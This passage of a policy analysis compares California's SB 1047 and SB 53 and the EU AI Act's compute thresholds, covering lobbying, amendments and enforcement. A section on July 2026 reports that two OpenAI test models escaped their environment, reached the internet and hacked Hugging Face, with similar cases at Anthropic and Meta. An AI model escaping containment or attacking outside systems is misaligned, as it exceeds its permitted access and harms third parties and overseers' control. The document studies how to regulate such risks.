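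Li's appointment angered supporters of SB 1047 because she had campaigned against it. Her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action doubted that the group would produce "anything meaningful". Li replied that if start-up founders and academics had a conflict of interest, so did the leaders of large technology companies, who had the most influence. She was right about those leaders, but she still had a conflict herself. Olle was too pessimistic, because the group's 2025 report became a basis for SB 53 (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

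## SB 53 and the return of the 10^26 threshold, 2025 to 2026

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because he thought training compute was the wrong test for deciding which models to regulate. Over the next year, his expert group published its advice on thresholds, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, with much lighter duties. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, although it uses the same compute threshold as SB 1047, 10^26 operations.

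### What the expert group said about thresholds

The group published its final report on 17 June 2025 and took no position on any bill. Contributors to the report came from both sides of the dispute over SB 1047. Joseph Gonzalez, a senior adviser, had helped lead the open letter asking for a veto, and Yoshua Bengio, who reviewed the draft, had supported the bill.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, describe four kinds of threshold and find problems with each:

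| What the threshold measures | Example | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees, revenue | Misses small companies with powerful models, and may include big firms that are only trying out AI |
| The cost of the model | Training compute | Predicts risk poorly and needs frequent updates |
| The model itself | Results on tests of dangerous capabilities | Experts disagree about which tests to trust, and results come only after development |
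| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | Known only after release, and developers of open models may never know it |

Their main advice was to choose a threshold that fits the law's purpose. A legislature that wants to protect start-ups might use revenue, while one that wants to prevent misuse might use capability tests. They also advised considering how early a developer can know whether the law applies, how easy the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does well on the first two, but outsiders can check it only with help from whoever runs the computing facility.

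The group concluded that compute thresholds "should not be used alone" and may work best as a first filter, which is also Heim and Koessler's view. It also cautioned against the usual measures of company size, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models. It wanted legislators to be able to change the metric as well as the number. More than 60 people and organisations had commented on the draft. Those who discussed compute disagreed about whether to keep it as a metric, but all accepted that it had significant flaws.

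This advice was sensible but hard to turn into a bill, because the group had reservations about compute and company size and considered the two more promising tests not yet practical. The report's closest thing to a model was the EU AI Act, which combines a compute threshold with a regulator's power to consider other criteria. California eventually combined compute with company size, despite the group's warnings about both.

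### How the bill changed between July and September 2025

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a bill on whistleblowers and CalCompute, the public computing cluster he had first proposed in SB 1047. In early July he amended it to add transparency duties for the largest AI companies, based on the expert group's recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Economic Security California Action and Encode, which had sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53. The Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as the third sponsor.

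An Assembly committee strengthened the bill in July, and amendments of 5 September then weakened it. Two analyses by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee show the difference:

| | July, with the committee's amendments | September, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Revenue test | $100 million for any duties | $500 million for the heavier duties |
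| Which of a developer's models count | All its foundation models | Only models above the compute threshold |
| Who can change the definitions | The attorney general, from 2027 | The legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Theft of model weights | Developers must report it | Developers must report it only if it leads to death or injury |
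| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on serious safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote in its September analysis that these changes were meant "to address opposition concerns", but it didn't say which opponent asked for which change. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The link between lobbying and the text is therefore better documented for SB 53 than for the EU's threshold, where the drafts give no reasons.

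The 10^26 threshold became more important when the final text narrowed which models the bill covered. Under the July version, a company that trained one model with more than 10^26 operations would have had to include all its foundation models in its safety protocol or explain why it left some out. That rule partly answered Newsom's complaint about small, specialised models. Under the final text, a company has no duty to assess a dangerous model trained with 10^25 operations, even if it also has a model above the threshold.

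Some of the September changes made the bill stricter. Catastrophic risk now meant a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, down from 100 in the July text. Companies with revenue below $100 million, which the July text had exempted completely, now had some basic duties if they passed the compute threshold.

The new penalty was also a smaller concession than it appears. In July, the $10 million maximum applied only to a company that repeatedly and knowingly created a serious risk. For an accidental violation that endangered nobody, the maximum was $10,000, and a company could avoid paying for its first such violation by correcting it within 30 days. The final law has no correction period and a single maximum of $1 million, which is a tenth of the earlier maximum for the worst violations but a hundred times the maximum for harmless accidental ones. The amount must still depend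 on how severe the violation is.

### Who has to comply

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from a score, can use a lot of compute, so excluding it would have left a large loophole.

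Suppose Meta had applied another 7 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning to Llama 3.1 405B. The total would have been

3.8 × 10^25 + 7 × 10^25 = 1.08 × 10^26 operations,

and the model would have passed the threshold. The result seems to be different if another company downloads Llama and does the same work. A "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to reach the threshold, and this company would have used only 7 × 10^25. SB 1047 would have made a company responsible for a covered model after fine-tuning it with 3 × 10^25 operations. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning.

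SB 53 classes a frontier developer as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, whereas SB 1047 used a $100 million training cost. A start-up that raises billions and trains an enormous model but has little revenue would have had full duties under SB 1047. Under SB 53 it has only the basic duties, and the law's civil penalties don't apply to it.

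The threshold's effect has also changed since 2024, when no known model had reached 10^26 operations. The committee cites a projection that some models in 2026 would use about 100 times as much training compute as models in 2023. If the largest models of 2023 took about 10^25 operations, the largest in 2026 would take about 10^27, ten times California's threshold. Wiener originally chose 10^26 to cover models larger than anyone had experience with, but by 2026 it was more likely to separate the leading developers from the rest.

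### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

| Subject | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Additional test | Training compute worth more than $100 million | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Write, publish and follow one, with the developer choosing the measures |
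| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Checks on cloud customers | Required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
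| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |

SB 53's main omission is a standard for how safe a model has to be. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects its model weights and whether it uses outside testers. But it can set its own limits and state that it uses no outside testers. Before releasing a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

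SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if they don't, even if nobody has been hurt. In this respect it is stricter than SB 1047 as amended in August 2024, which allowed penalties against developers only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 also lets the state penalise large developers for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Anthropic unsuccessfully asked in 2024 for the state to have a similar power.

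The drawback is that a company can reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less. It can also revise its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law doesn't discourage companies from promising less, though public criticism may.

The state also cannot easily tell whether a company has followed its framework. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The audits planned for 2030 would have helped. The maximum penalty is also small, at 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the large tier. ARI quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

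Whistleblowers matter more in a law without audits, so narrowing their protection was one of the most important concessions. SB 53 protects only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower rules, and an outside tester who finds that a company has ignored its framework has no protection under SB 53. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for the gap.

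### What the companies asked for and obtained

Anthropic supported SB 53 in a letter reproduced in the committee's September analysis. The company wrote that the bill's duties would "formalize practices" that it and other leading developers already followed. Without a law, it argued, competition could tempt companies to cut back their safety work and disclose less about it. This is a good argument for binding rules, because a company that keeps a voluntary promise has no assurance that its rivals will do the same. Anthropic also had to change little to comply, because it already published a safety framework and reports on its models.

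Anthropic gained a lot from the change from SB 1047 to SB 53. The new law requires no checks on cloud customers, allows 15 days to report incidents and protects fewer whistleblowers, all changes Wiener had largely refused to make in 2024. The 15-day period was already in the July text, so Anthropic's September endorsement cannot have produced it. Wiener may have started from a list of what had made SB 1047 difficult to pass.

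OpenAI opposed the bill. In August 2025 it wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The concern behind this was reasonable, since describing the same tests in three different formats adds little safety. But if a company signed and then broke its promises, California would have had to wait for Brussels or Washington to act.

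The final law meets a small part of OpenAI's request. California's Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's rules on reporting incidents, if the federal standard is equivalent or stricter. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then breaks it also violates SB 53. The option doesn't extend to the framework or the reports on new models, and the EU code doesn't qualify. Companies can still use one document for several jurisdictions if it contains everything California requires.

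Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had written or lobbied against SB 1047 under their own names. Neither they nor OpenAI are on the committee's list of registered opponents of SB 53. Most of the public opposition this time came from trade associations. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA, the trade group that Google had funded heavily in 2024, said they would oppose it unless Wiener made more changes. After Newsom signed the bill, Meta called it a positive step, while Andreessen Horowitz objected that it still regulated how companies develop AI. A trade association's letter is imperfect evidence of what any one member wanted, so Google's position is the hardest to establish.

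The three associations in the last group sent a joint letter after the September amendments. They thanked Wiener for the improvements and then made further requests:

- base the law on a model's risk, not its developer's size;
- make clear that developers are not responsible for models that unrelated companies have substantially modified;
- let companies leave out trade secrets without having to justify it;
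- rely on existing whistleblower law;
- give companies at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty.

Newsom signed the bill without any of these changes. The associations had received their main concessions before they wrote the letter.

In their first request, they complained that SB 53 spared small developers, though industry groups had spent much of 2024 warning that SB 1047 would hurt small companies. They quoted the expert group's warning about DeepSeek. They were right that revenue is a weak indicator of how dangerous a model is, but DeepSeek is a poor example for their case. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), its latest models fell below the 10^26 threshold, so the heavier duties would not have applied to them even if Wiener had removed the revenue test. To cover them, he would have had to lower the compute threshold or add a capability test.

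The associations had a stronger argument about penalties. A maximum of $1 million for a late document is hard to defend when the July text had a separate, much lower limit for harmless mistakes. A court would be unlikely to impose the full amount for a late document, because the penalty must reflect severity, but restoring the July text's correction period would have done the public very little harm.

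### The incidents of July 2026

The narrower definition of an incident soon mattered. In late July 2026, two models OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the hack did not trigger SB 53's disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar cases within days.

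Under the final text, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July 2025 text also included damage to "rights in money or property", so OpenAI might have had to report the hack under that version, depending on what damage Hugging Face suffered. The rule is meant to give the state early warning, and it does that poorly if it mostly applies after somebody has been hurt.

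On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. According to Constantin, OpenAI was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law. Its definition was narrow, and the new duty would also have applied to its competitors, two of which had just had the same problem. Still, OpenAI was asking for an additional duty under a law it had opposed a year earlier, which is unusual in the history of these bills.

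OpenAI made the request only ten days before the legislative session ended. The problem apparently remained in November, when *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still listed better reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to work on.

### Political committees and the federal government

The largest sums entered the dispute as the legislature was finishing SB 53. In August 2025, Meta set up its California committee, which it funded with $20 million, to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry. That month, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a national network of committees that announced more than $100 million in commitments. Anthropic later gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

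These committees could spend far more than the companies had ever reported spending on lobbying in Sacramento. Meta's $20 million is about 55 times what it reported for lobbying there in the third quarter of 2024. The associations' objections, some already made in a July letter, are a simpler explanation for the amendments of 5 September than the committees' announcements. Legislators may have noticed the announcements, which came shortly before the amendments, but nothing published shows that they reacted.

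By December 2026, this spending had not led to any known change to SB 53. It is more likely to affect the law later, through the officials who will decide on any amendments. In November 2026, Californians elected the whole Assembly, half of the Senate and a successor to Newsom, who could not run again.

President Trump also sided with opponents of state AI laws. In December 2025, he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify ones it considered too burdensome. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the administration still needed a court ruling or an act of Congress. SB 53 provides that it gives way to federal law wherever the two conflict.

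SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, when Singer and colleagues described how California should implement it, and Congress had not replaced it. In late September, executives of leading AI companies had met Trump in Washington to endorse a federal approach based on self-regulation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Such voluntary commitments do not release a company from its duties under California law. New York had amended its RAISE Act to resemble SB 53, and Illinois had passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

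SB 53 also gave the industry some of the uniformity it wanted from Washington. Under one of the concessions made in September, the law overrides any rules that California's cities and counties adopted from 2025 onwards on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### Whether the threshold has changed

Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026, and neither changed the threshold. SB 813 sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, as reported in Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may audit a company's compliance with state law.

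The laws regulate auditors but do not require frontier developers to hire one, so they do not restore the audit requirement removed from SB 53. But they weaken a practical objection to such a requirement, that too few people were qualified to do the audits. The July 2025 text had delayed its audit requirement until 2030 for this reason, and the register should be ready a year earlier. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because it feared California would set separate standards while national and international ones were still developing. OpenAI supported them and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements. If Congress did so, and the federal law overrode California's, a capability test could replace the compute threshold.

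The first official review of the threshold is due by 1 January 2027. The Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It has to consider federal and international thresholds, how early and easily a company can tell whether the law applies to it, and whether outsiders can verify this. These criteria closely follow the expert group's advice. The department can recommend a capability test in place of the compute threshold, or a different revenue figure.

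Changing SB 53's compute threshold now requires a new bill. SB 1047 would have let an agency revise its threshold by regulation, and the July version of SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power. Companies that want to keep 10^26 have several chances to block a lower number, but those that want a higher one face the same obstacles.

Some of the people who worked on the state's advice have since moved to the companies it concerns. Cuéllar, one of the three leaders of Newsom's expert group and a co-author of *Trust but Verify*, now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on that report, is at OpenAI. Another co-author, Michael Chen, joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. All three finished their work on the report before moving, and few people outside the industry know the subject as well as they do. But two of them now work for AI companies while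 the state is deciding whom the law should cover. According to Singer and colleagues, that question was still open in November 2026.

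## The campaign to raise the EU threshold, 2025 to 2026

On 23 June 2025, Microsoft sent Germany's economy ministry a three-page paper, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*. Microsoft asked for the systemic-risk threshold to rise from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, the figure California had used in SB 1047. It argued that the existing threshold was too blunt and covered models less capable than lawmakers had intended. It wanted the Commission to speed up the delegated act needed for the change, ideally so that the new figure applied before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August.

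In part of the paper, Microsoft answers a question from the Commission's public consultation on its guidelines, which had closed a month earlier. The company was now putting its case to a national government, and the timing was useful because the Commission showed the member states an early version of the guidelines a week later. Microsoft had sent the ministry five other papers on the AI Act since December 2024, according to its entry in the German lobby register, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025).

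The guidelines could settle which operations count towards the 10^25 threshold, though they could not change the threshold itself. Several of Microsoft's other requests were about which operations to count.

### Synthetic data and modified models

Microsoft wanted developers to exclude the compute they use to generate synthetic training data when they calculate training compute. It argued that a developer rarely uses a whole synthetic dataset in the final training run and cannot work out how much compute went into the part it keeps.

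The Commission refused. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, count the compute used to generate private synthetic data towards the 10^25 threshold. The Commission exempts only publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data.

The difference can decide whether a model is covered. Suppose a company uses a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B to write 5 trillion tokens of private training text. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the text requires

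2 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) ≈ 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

The company then trains a new model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, including the generated text:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The total is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. Under Microsoft's proposal, only the second figure would count, and the model would be well below the threshold.

The Commission already lets developers leave out the compute used to train the larger "teacher" model. If they could also leave out the compute used to generate text with it, distillation would become an even easier way to stay below the threshold. Microsoft had a better point about record-keeping, because a company may have generated its data over several years and for several purposes. But the Commission's 30% margin of error makes imperfect records less of a problem.

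Microsoft had more success on modified models. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* explains that, under the Commission's April draft, a company that modified someone else's model could take on the systemic-risk duties if the combined compute for the original and the modification exceeded 10^25. Microsoft objected that a small firm could cross the threshold by making a minor change to a model just below it. Firms might even avoid small safety improvements for this reason.

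Under the final guidelines, a company instead normally becomes responsible for a modified model, as its provider, only if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it with 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the April draft could have imposed the systemic-risk duties on the second company. Under the final guidelines, the second company has no duties as a model provider, because its modification used only 22% of the original compute. If it used 4 × 10^24, or 44%, it would become a provider and probably also have the systemic-risk duties, since the Commission tells developers to include the compute behind any existing weights they build on.

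The new rule is stricter for companies that don't know how much compute the original developer used. Suppose a company uses 10^25 FLOP to modify a systemic-risk model trained with 10^26. If it knows the original figure, it has no provider duties, because its modification used only 10% as much compute. If it doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the limit falls to a third of 10^25, and the company has to meet the systemic-risk duties. Microsoft had warned that companies might lack this information. Requiring developers to share the figure with them would solve the problem, but Microsoft described it as potentially "highly sensitive".

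It is unclear whether Microsoft's objection prompted the change. Few companies benefited from it immediately. According to Pinsent Masons, the AI Office had assumed that no existing modification was large enough to trigger the systemic-risk duties.

### A capability test instead of compute

Microsoft accepted compute as the best metric available for the time being. It considered the volume of training data a worse measure, because quality matters more. It ranked the amount of money invested lower still. But it preferred direct tests of capability and wanted them as an "optional alternative" to the compute threshold. It conceded that these tests could not yet replace the threshold, because there were no standard methods and models soon reached the top scores on many benchmarks.

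If developers can choose which test applies, a capability test can only reduce the number of models covered, because companies above the compute threshold would use it to avoid coverage and those below would have no reason to use it.

Microsoft also wanted an easier test for models derived from one that had already passed through a safety assessment. The third draft of the EU's code of practice let a developer skip repeat safety work if the new model scored no higher than the original on all leading benchmarks of general capability. Microsoft proposed requiring this in only a majority of relevant categories, and suggested six categories, including scientific reasoning, long documents, autonomy and software engineering. A model could then become much better at autonomy and software engineering, the two abilities that matter most for cyberattacks, and still pass if it did not improve in the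 other four. Such a model might still have failed the draft's other conditions, including that the developer could not reasonably expect its changes to increase general capabilities.

The Commission explained in its guidelines how a developer can use benchmark results to rebut the presumption of systemic risk, but it did not add an optional test. The developer can submit actual or forecast scores to show that its model is not among the most advanced. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It cannot rely on its own safety measures, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risk.

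The European Commission's standard for "most advanced" changes over time, so a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP has a better chance of being released from the duties in 2026 than the same model would have had in 2024. This gives some developers the relief that Microsoft wanted from a higher threshold, but each developer has to apply for it and the Commission has to examine every application.

### Trade associations and governments

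Trade associations objected more to using compute as the measure than to the 10^25 figure itself. On 21 May, the software association BSA (2025) urged the Commission to replace rigid compute thresholds with a more flexible approach based on risk. In a statement the same day, BSA (2025) added that the thresholds created legal uncertainty and might cover the wrong companies. Banks and other financial firms were concerned about the much lower threshold at which a model counts as general-purpose. Their association, AFME, accepted the draft figure of 10^22 for the moment in *Commission guidelines to clarify the scope of the general purpose AI rules*, but objected to using compute alone.

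CCIA Europe, the European arm of the trade group that Google funded heavily in California, wanted more time. It pointed out in June 2025 that the duties would begin in less than two months, while the code of practice, the guidelines and the template for summarising training data were all still missing (CCIA Europe, 2025). This was a fair complaint about the Commission's delays. Microsoft also asked for a grace period, but only for companies that signed the code. The duties began on schedule on 2 August 2025, but the Act had always delayed the Commission's power to fine model developers for another year, so companies had some of the time they wanted.

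Microsoft is the only large developer known to have asked for a threshold of 10^26. Mistral, Google, Meta and OpenAI may have made similar requests privately or through their trade associations, but none is on record with a number of its own.

France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported at the end of July in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. France had asked for a review when it approved the Act in February 2024, and its interest had since become more concrete. The threshold did not cover the French company Mistral when negotiators agreed on it. By February 2025, however, the research group Epoch AI, which tracks the compute used for AI models, put Mistral Large 2, one of the company's main models, above the 10^25 threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk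 designations* (2025).

Germany's interest is less obvious. The other two examples LexisNexis gives, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are American. German companies that adapt other firms' models might eventually benefit from a higher threshold, but hardly any were modifying models heavily enough for the threshold to affect them.

In October 2025, Germany asked instead for the criteria for high-impact capabilities to go beyond computing power, according to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*. The request was in a ten-page list of wishes for the Digital Omnibus, a planned revision of EU digital law, which Germany sent to the Commission and the other governments. It was a small part of the list, in which Germany also proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems by a year.

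The Act already let the Commission consider factors other than compute when it designated a model below the threshold or assessed a rebuttal. But it had no general rule exempting groups of models above 10^25 without individual decisions. Extra criteria could create such a rule, though heise does not report which criteria the German government had in mind.

Microsoft had asked the German economy ministry for both a higher threshold and an alternative to compute, and the government's position came to resemble the company's. This is weak evidence that Microsoft changed the government's mind, because France had asked for a review more than a year before Microsoft's paper, and German ministers had heard complaints about the compute test from Aleph Alpha in 2023.

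### Why safety experts also wanted a higher number

On 10 July 2025, independent experts who had helped write the risk-related parts of the EU's code of practice called for a higher compute threshold. They also wanted the AI Office to get far more staff, review the code regularly and set enforcement priorities for new capabilities, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). Bertuzzi reported that Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, was among the experts who favoured revising the threshold. They wanted to combine the revision with a way for developers to rebut their classification.

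These requests suggest that the experts wanted the office, which is small, to concentrate on the most capable models. Microsoft also wanted fewer models in the upper tier, but it asked for nothing that would make supervision of the remaining ones stricter. If the Commission raised the threshold without hiring more people or reviewing the code, it would satisfy Microsoft but only partly satisfy the experts.

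The agreement also covered only the direction of the change. Neither report gives a figure from the experts, so neither shows that they supported a tenfold increase.

### How far the threshold has fallen behind

More models exceed the 10^25 threshold than in 2023, when perhaps a handful did, but published counts differ widely. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 at the end of 2024. In April 2026, the blog Tech Jacks Solutions counted 12, citing Epoch AI's database. A month later, the blog's *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reported more than 30, also citing Epoch AI. The earlier figure covered only "notable" models, so the two counts may not have covered the same group. Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months.

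Whether the threshold is too low depends on its purpose, so a larger number of covered models does not by itself show that it is.

If the aim is to identify models near the frontier, the threshold has to rise as the frontier moves. Suppose the compute used for leading models grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate Andreessen Horowitz cited in 2024. To keep its position relative to them, a threshold of 10^25 set in December 2023 would have to be

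T = 10^25 × 4.1^t

after t years. That gives about 8 × 10^25 in June 2025, so Microsoft's proposal was reasonable on this view, although its paper contains no such calculation. By December 2026 the formula gives about 7 × 10^26, and even Microsoft's figure would be too low.

If the threshold is meant to identify models that can do serious harm, it should be lowered. A model that could help someone attack a hospital's computers in 2023 can probably still do so in 2026, and better algorithms let more developers build a similar one. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every year, the threshold would have to fall to 1.25 × 10^24 by December 2026.

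On these assumptions, the two aims lead to thresholds that differ by a factor of more than 500. I think the Act's wording favours a higher threshold, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. But a model does not become safer when a competitor releases a better one. The case for exempting older models is convincing only if the duties have turned out to be unnecessary for them or if defences have improved.

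Raising the threshold also would not fix the weaknesses of compute as a measure of capability. According to LexisNexis, more efficient training, distillation and reinforcement learning have weakened the link between the size of the initial training run and a model's capability. Efficient training and distillation produce capable models with fewer operations, so the Act would miss more of these models if the threshold were higher. DeepSeek's 2025 models, for example, would have been below Microsoft's threshold.

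This criticism overstates the problem that reinforcement learning poses for the EU's test. The EU counts cumulative compute, so a developer cannot escape the threshold by moving work from the initial run to later training. Later training does make the total harder to predict. A company that expects to use 8 × 10^24 FLOP does not have to notify the Commission at first, but it has to keep counting throughout the model's life and notify the Commission if later training will take the total above 10^25.

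### What the Joint Research Centre's studies propose

In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published outside studies on how to measure, check and update the threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose regular reviews of the threshold, with regulators and groups of experts assessing it between reviews, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. Lennart Heim, who had co-written the 2024 defence of compute thresholds, was a co-author.

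Regular reviews would give companies some warning of a change and spare the Commission from deciding each time whether to start a review. They would also create a regular occasion for lobbying. Experts could make it harder for a company to win a change that benefits only itself, provided they published their reasons.

The studies also address the EU's reliance on figures supplied by developers. One possible check is to compare a compute estimate based on the chips and training time with one based on the size of the model and its training data. At the speed Meta achieved, its cluster of 16,384 chips would take about 67 days to perform the 3.8 × 10^25 operations used for Llama 3.1 405B. If a company had used a similar cluster for the same time but calculated only 9 × 10^24 operations from the size of its model and data, the Commission would have good reason to ask why. Other possible checks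 include protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters, which might also reveal training runs that a company had not declared.

Erben and colleagues suggest that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to a training run, and they want it to be clearer how certain a developer must be that it will cross the threshold. The July guidelines already told developers to estimate their total before the main run starts. Microsoft and the researchers agreed on the need for standard methods of measuring compute, which would help companies that want legal certainty and regulators who want comparable figures.

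### The Commission's delay

In July 2025, the Commission planned to tell the member states about its work on the threshold at a meeting on 18 September. According to Bertuzzi, it preferred to keep the subject out of the Digital Omnibus. A practical reason was that the Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, whereas Parliament and the Council would have had to negotiate any change made through the Omnibus. Keeping it out also meant that the Commission would be responsible for any delay.

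The Commission presented the Omnibus on 19 November. Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* summarises the main proposed changes, which covered deadlines, transparency duties, the role of the AI Office and the rules for high-risk systems, but not the compute threshold.

In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, the part of the Act that Germany had asked to change. The procedures for enforcing the model rules, including fines, were first on the list. By April the Commission had draft procedures ready for consultation. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026)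 said the draft needed "significant improvements".

The review of the threshold moved more slowly. In April the Commission had still not committed to a new number, although governments and experts had been asking for one since the previous summer. Bertuzzi saw a conflict between keeping the rules up to date and keeping them predictable. Companies plan large training runs months ahead, and frequent changes to the threshold make it harder for them to know which duties will apply. But an increase would only have removed duties, so it would have disrupted few plans. Predictability is a better reason to announce a timetable than to leave the threshold unchanged.

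The European Parliament and Council of the EU's final *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) followed on 8 July 2026. Its opening recitals cover changes on subjects such as late technical standards, staff training in AI, and a ban on systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, but they do not mention the compute threshold. The Commission had also wanted to deal with the threshold separately, so the Omnibus is unlikely to have changed the 10^25 figure in Article 51.

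As of early December 2026, no delegated act to change the threshold is known to have been proposed or adopted. The campaign had support among companies, governments and safety experts, but the threshold negotiators set in 2023 was apparently still in place 16 months after the date Microsoft had suggested.

### Enforcement from August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order developers to reduce risks and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

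These fines give some support to the French and German argument about smaller companies. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with turnover below €500 million, so a company with €100 million in turnover could be fined up to 15% of it, while the limit for the largest companies is 3%. SB 53's civil penalties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. A court or regulator would normally consider a company's circumstances before setting a fine, but a European start-up with a model above 10^25 FLOP has more to lose from a low threshold than an American one has under California's law.

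The Commission also has limited capacity to examine models. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If more than 30 models are above the threshold, that is about one person per model, and the same office has to consider any rebuttals. This is a good practical argument for raising the threshold, though hiring more staff would also help.

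The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. The office therefore already treats some companies as upper-tier. It did not need to designate their models individually, because the presumption applies automatically. The Commission is not known to have announced any such designation. The office also opened a whistleblower channel, one of the safeguards in the Joint Research Centre's studies.

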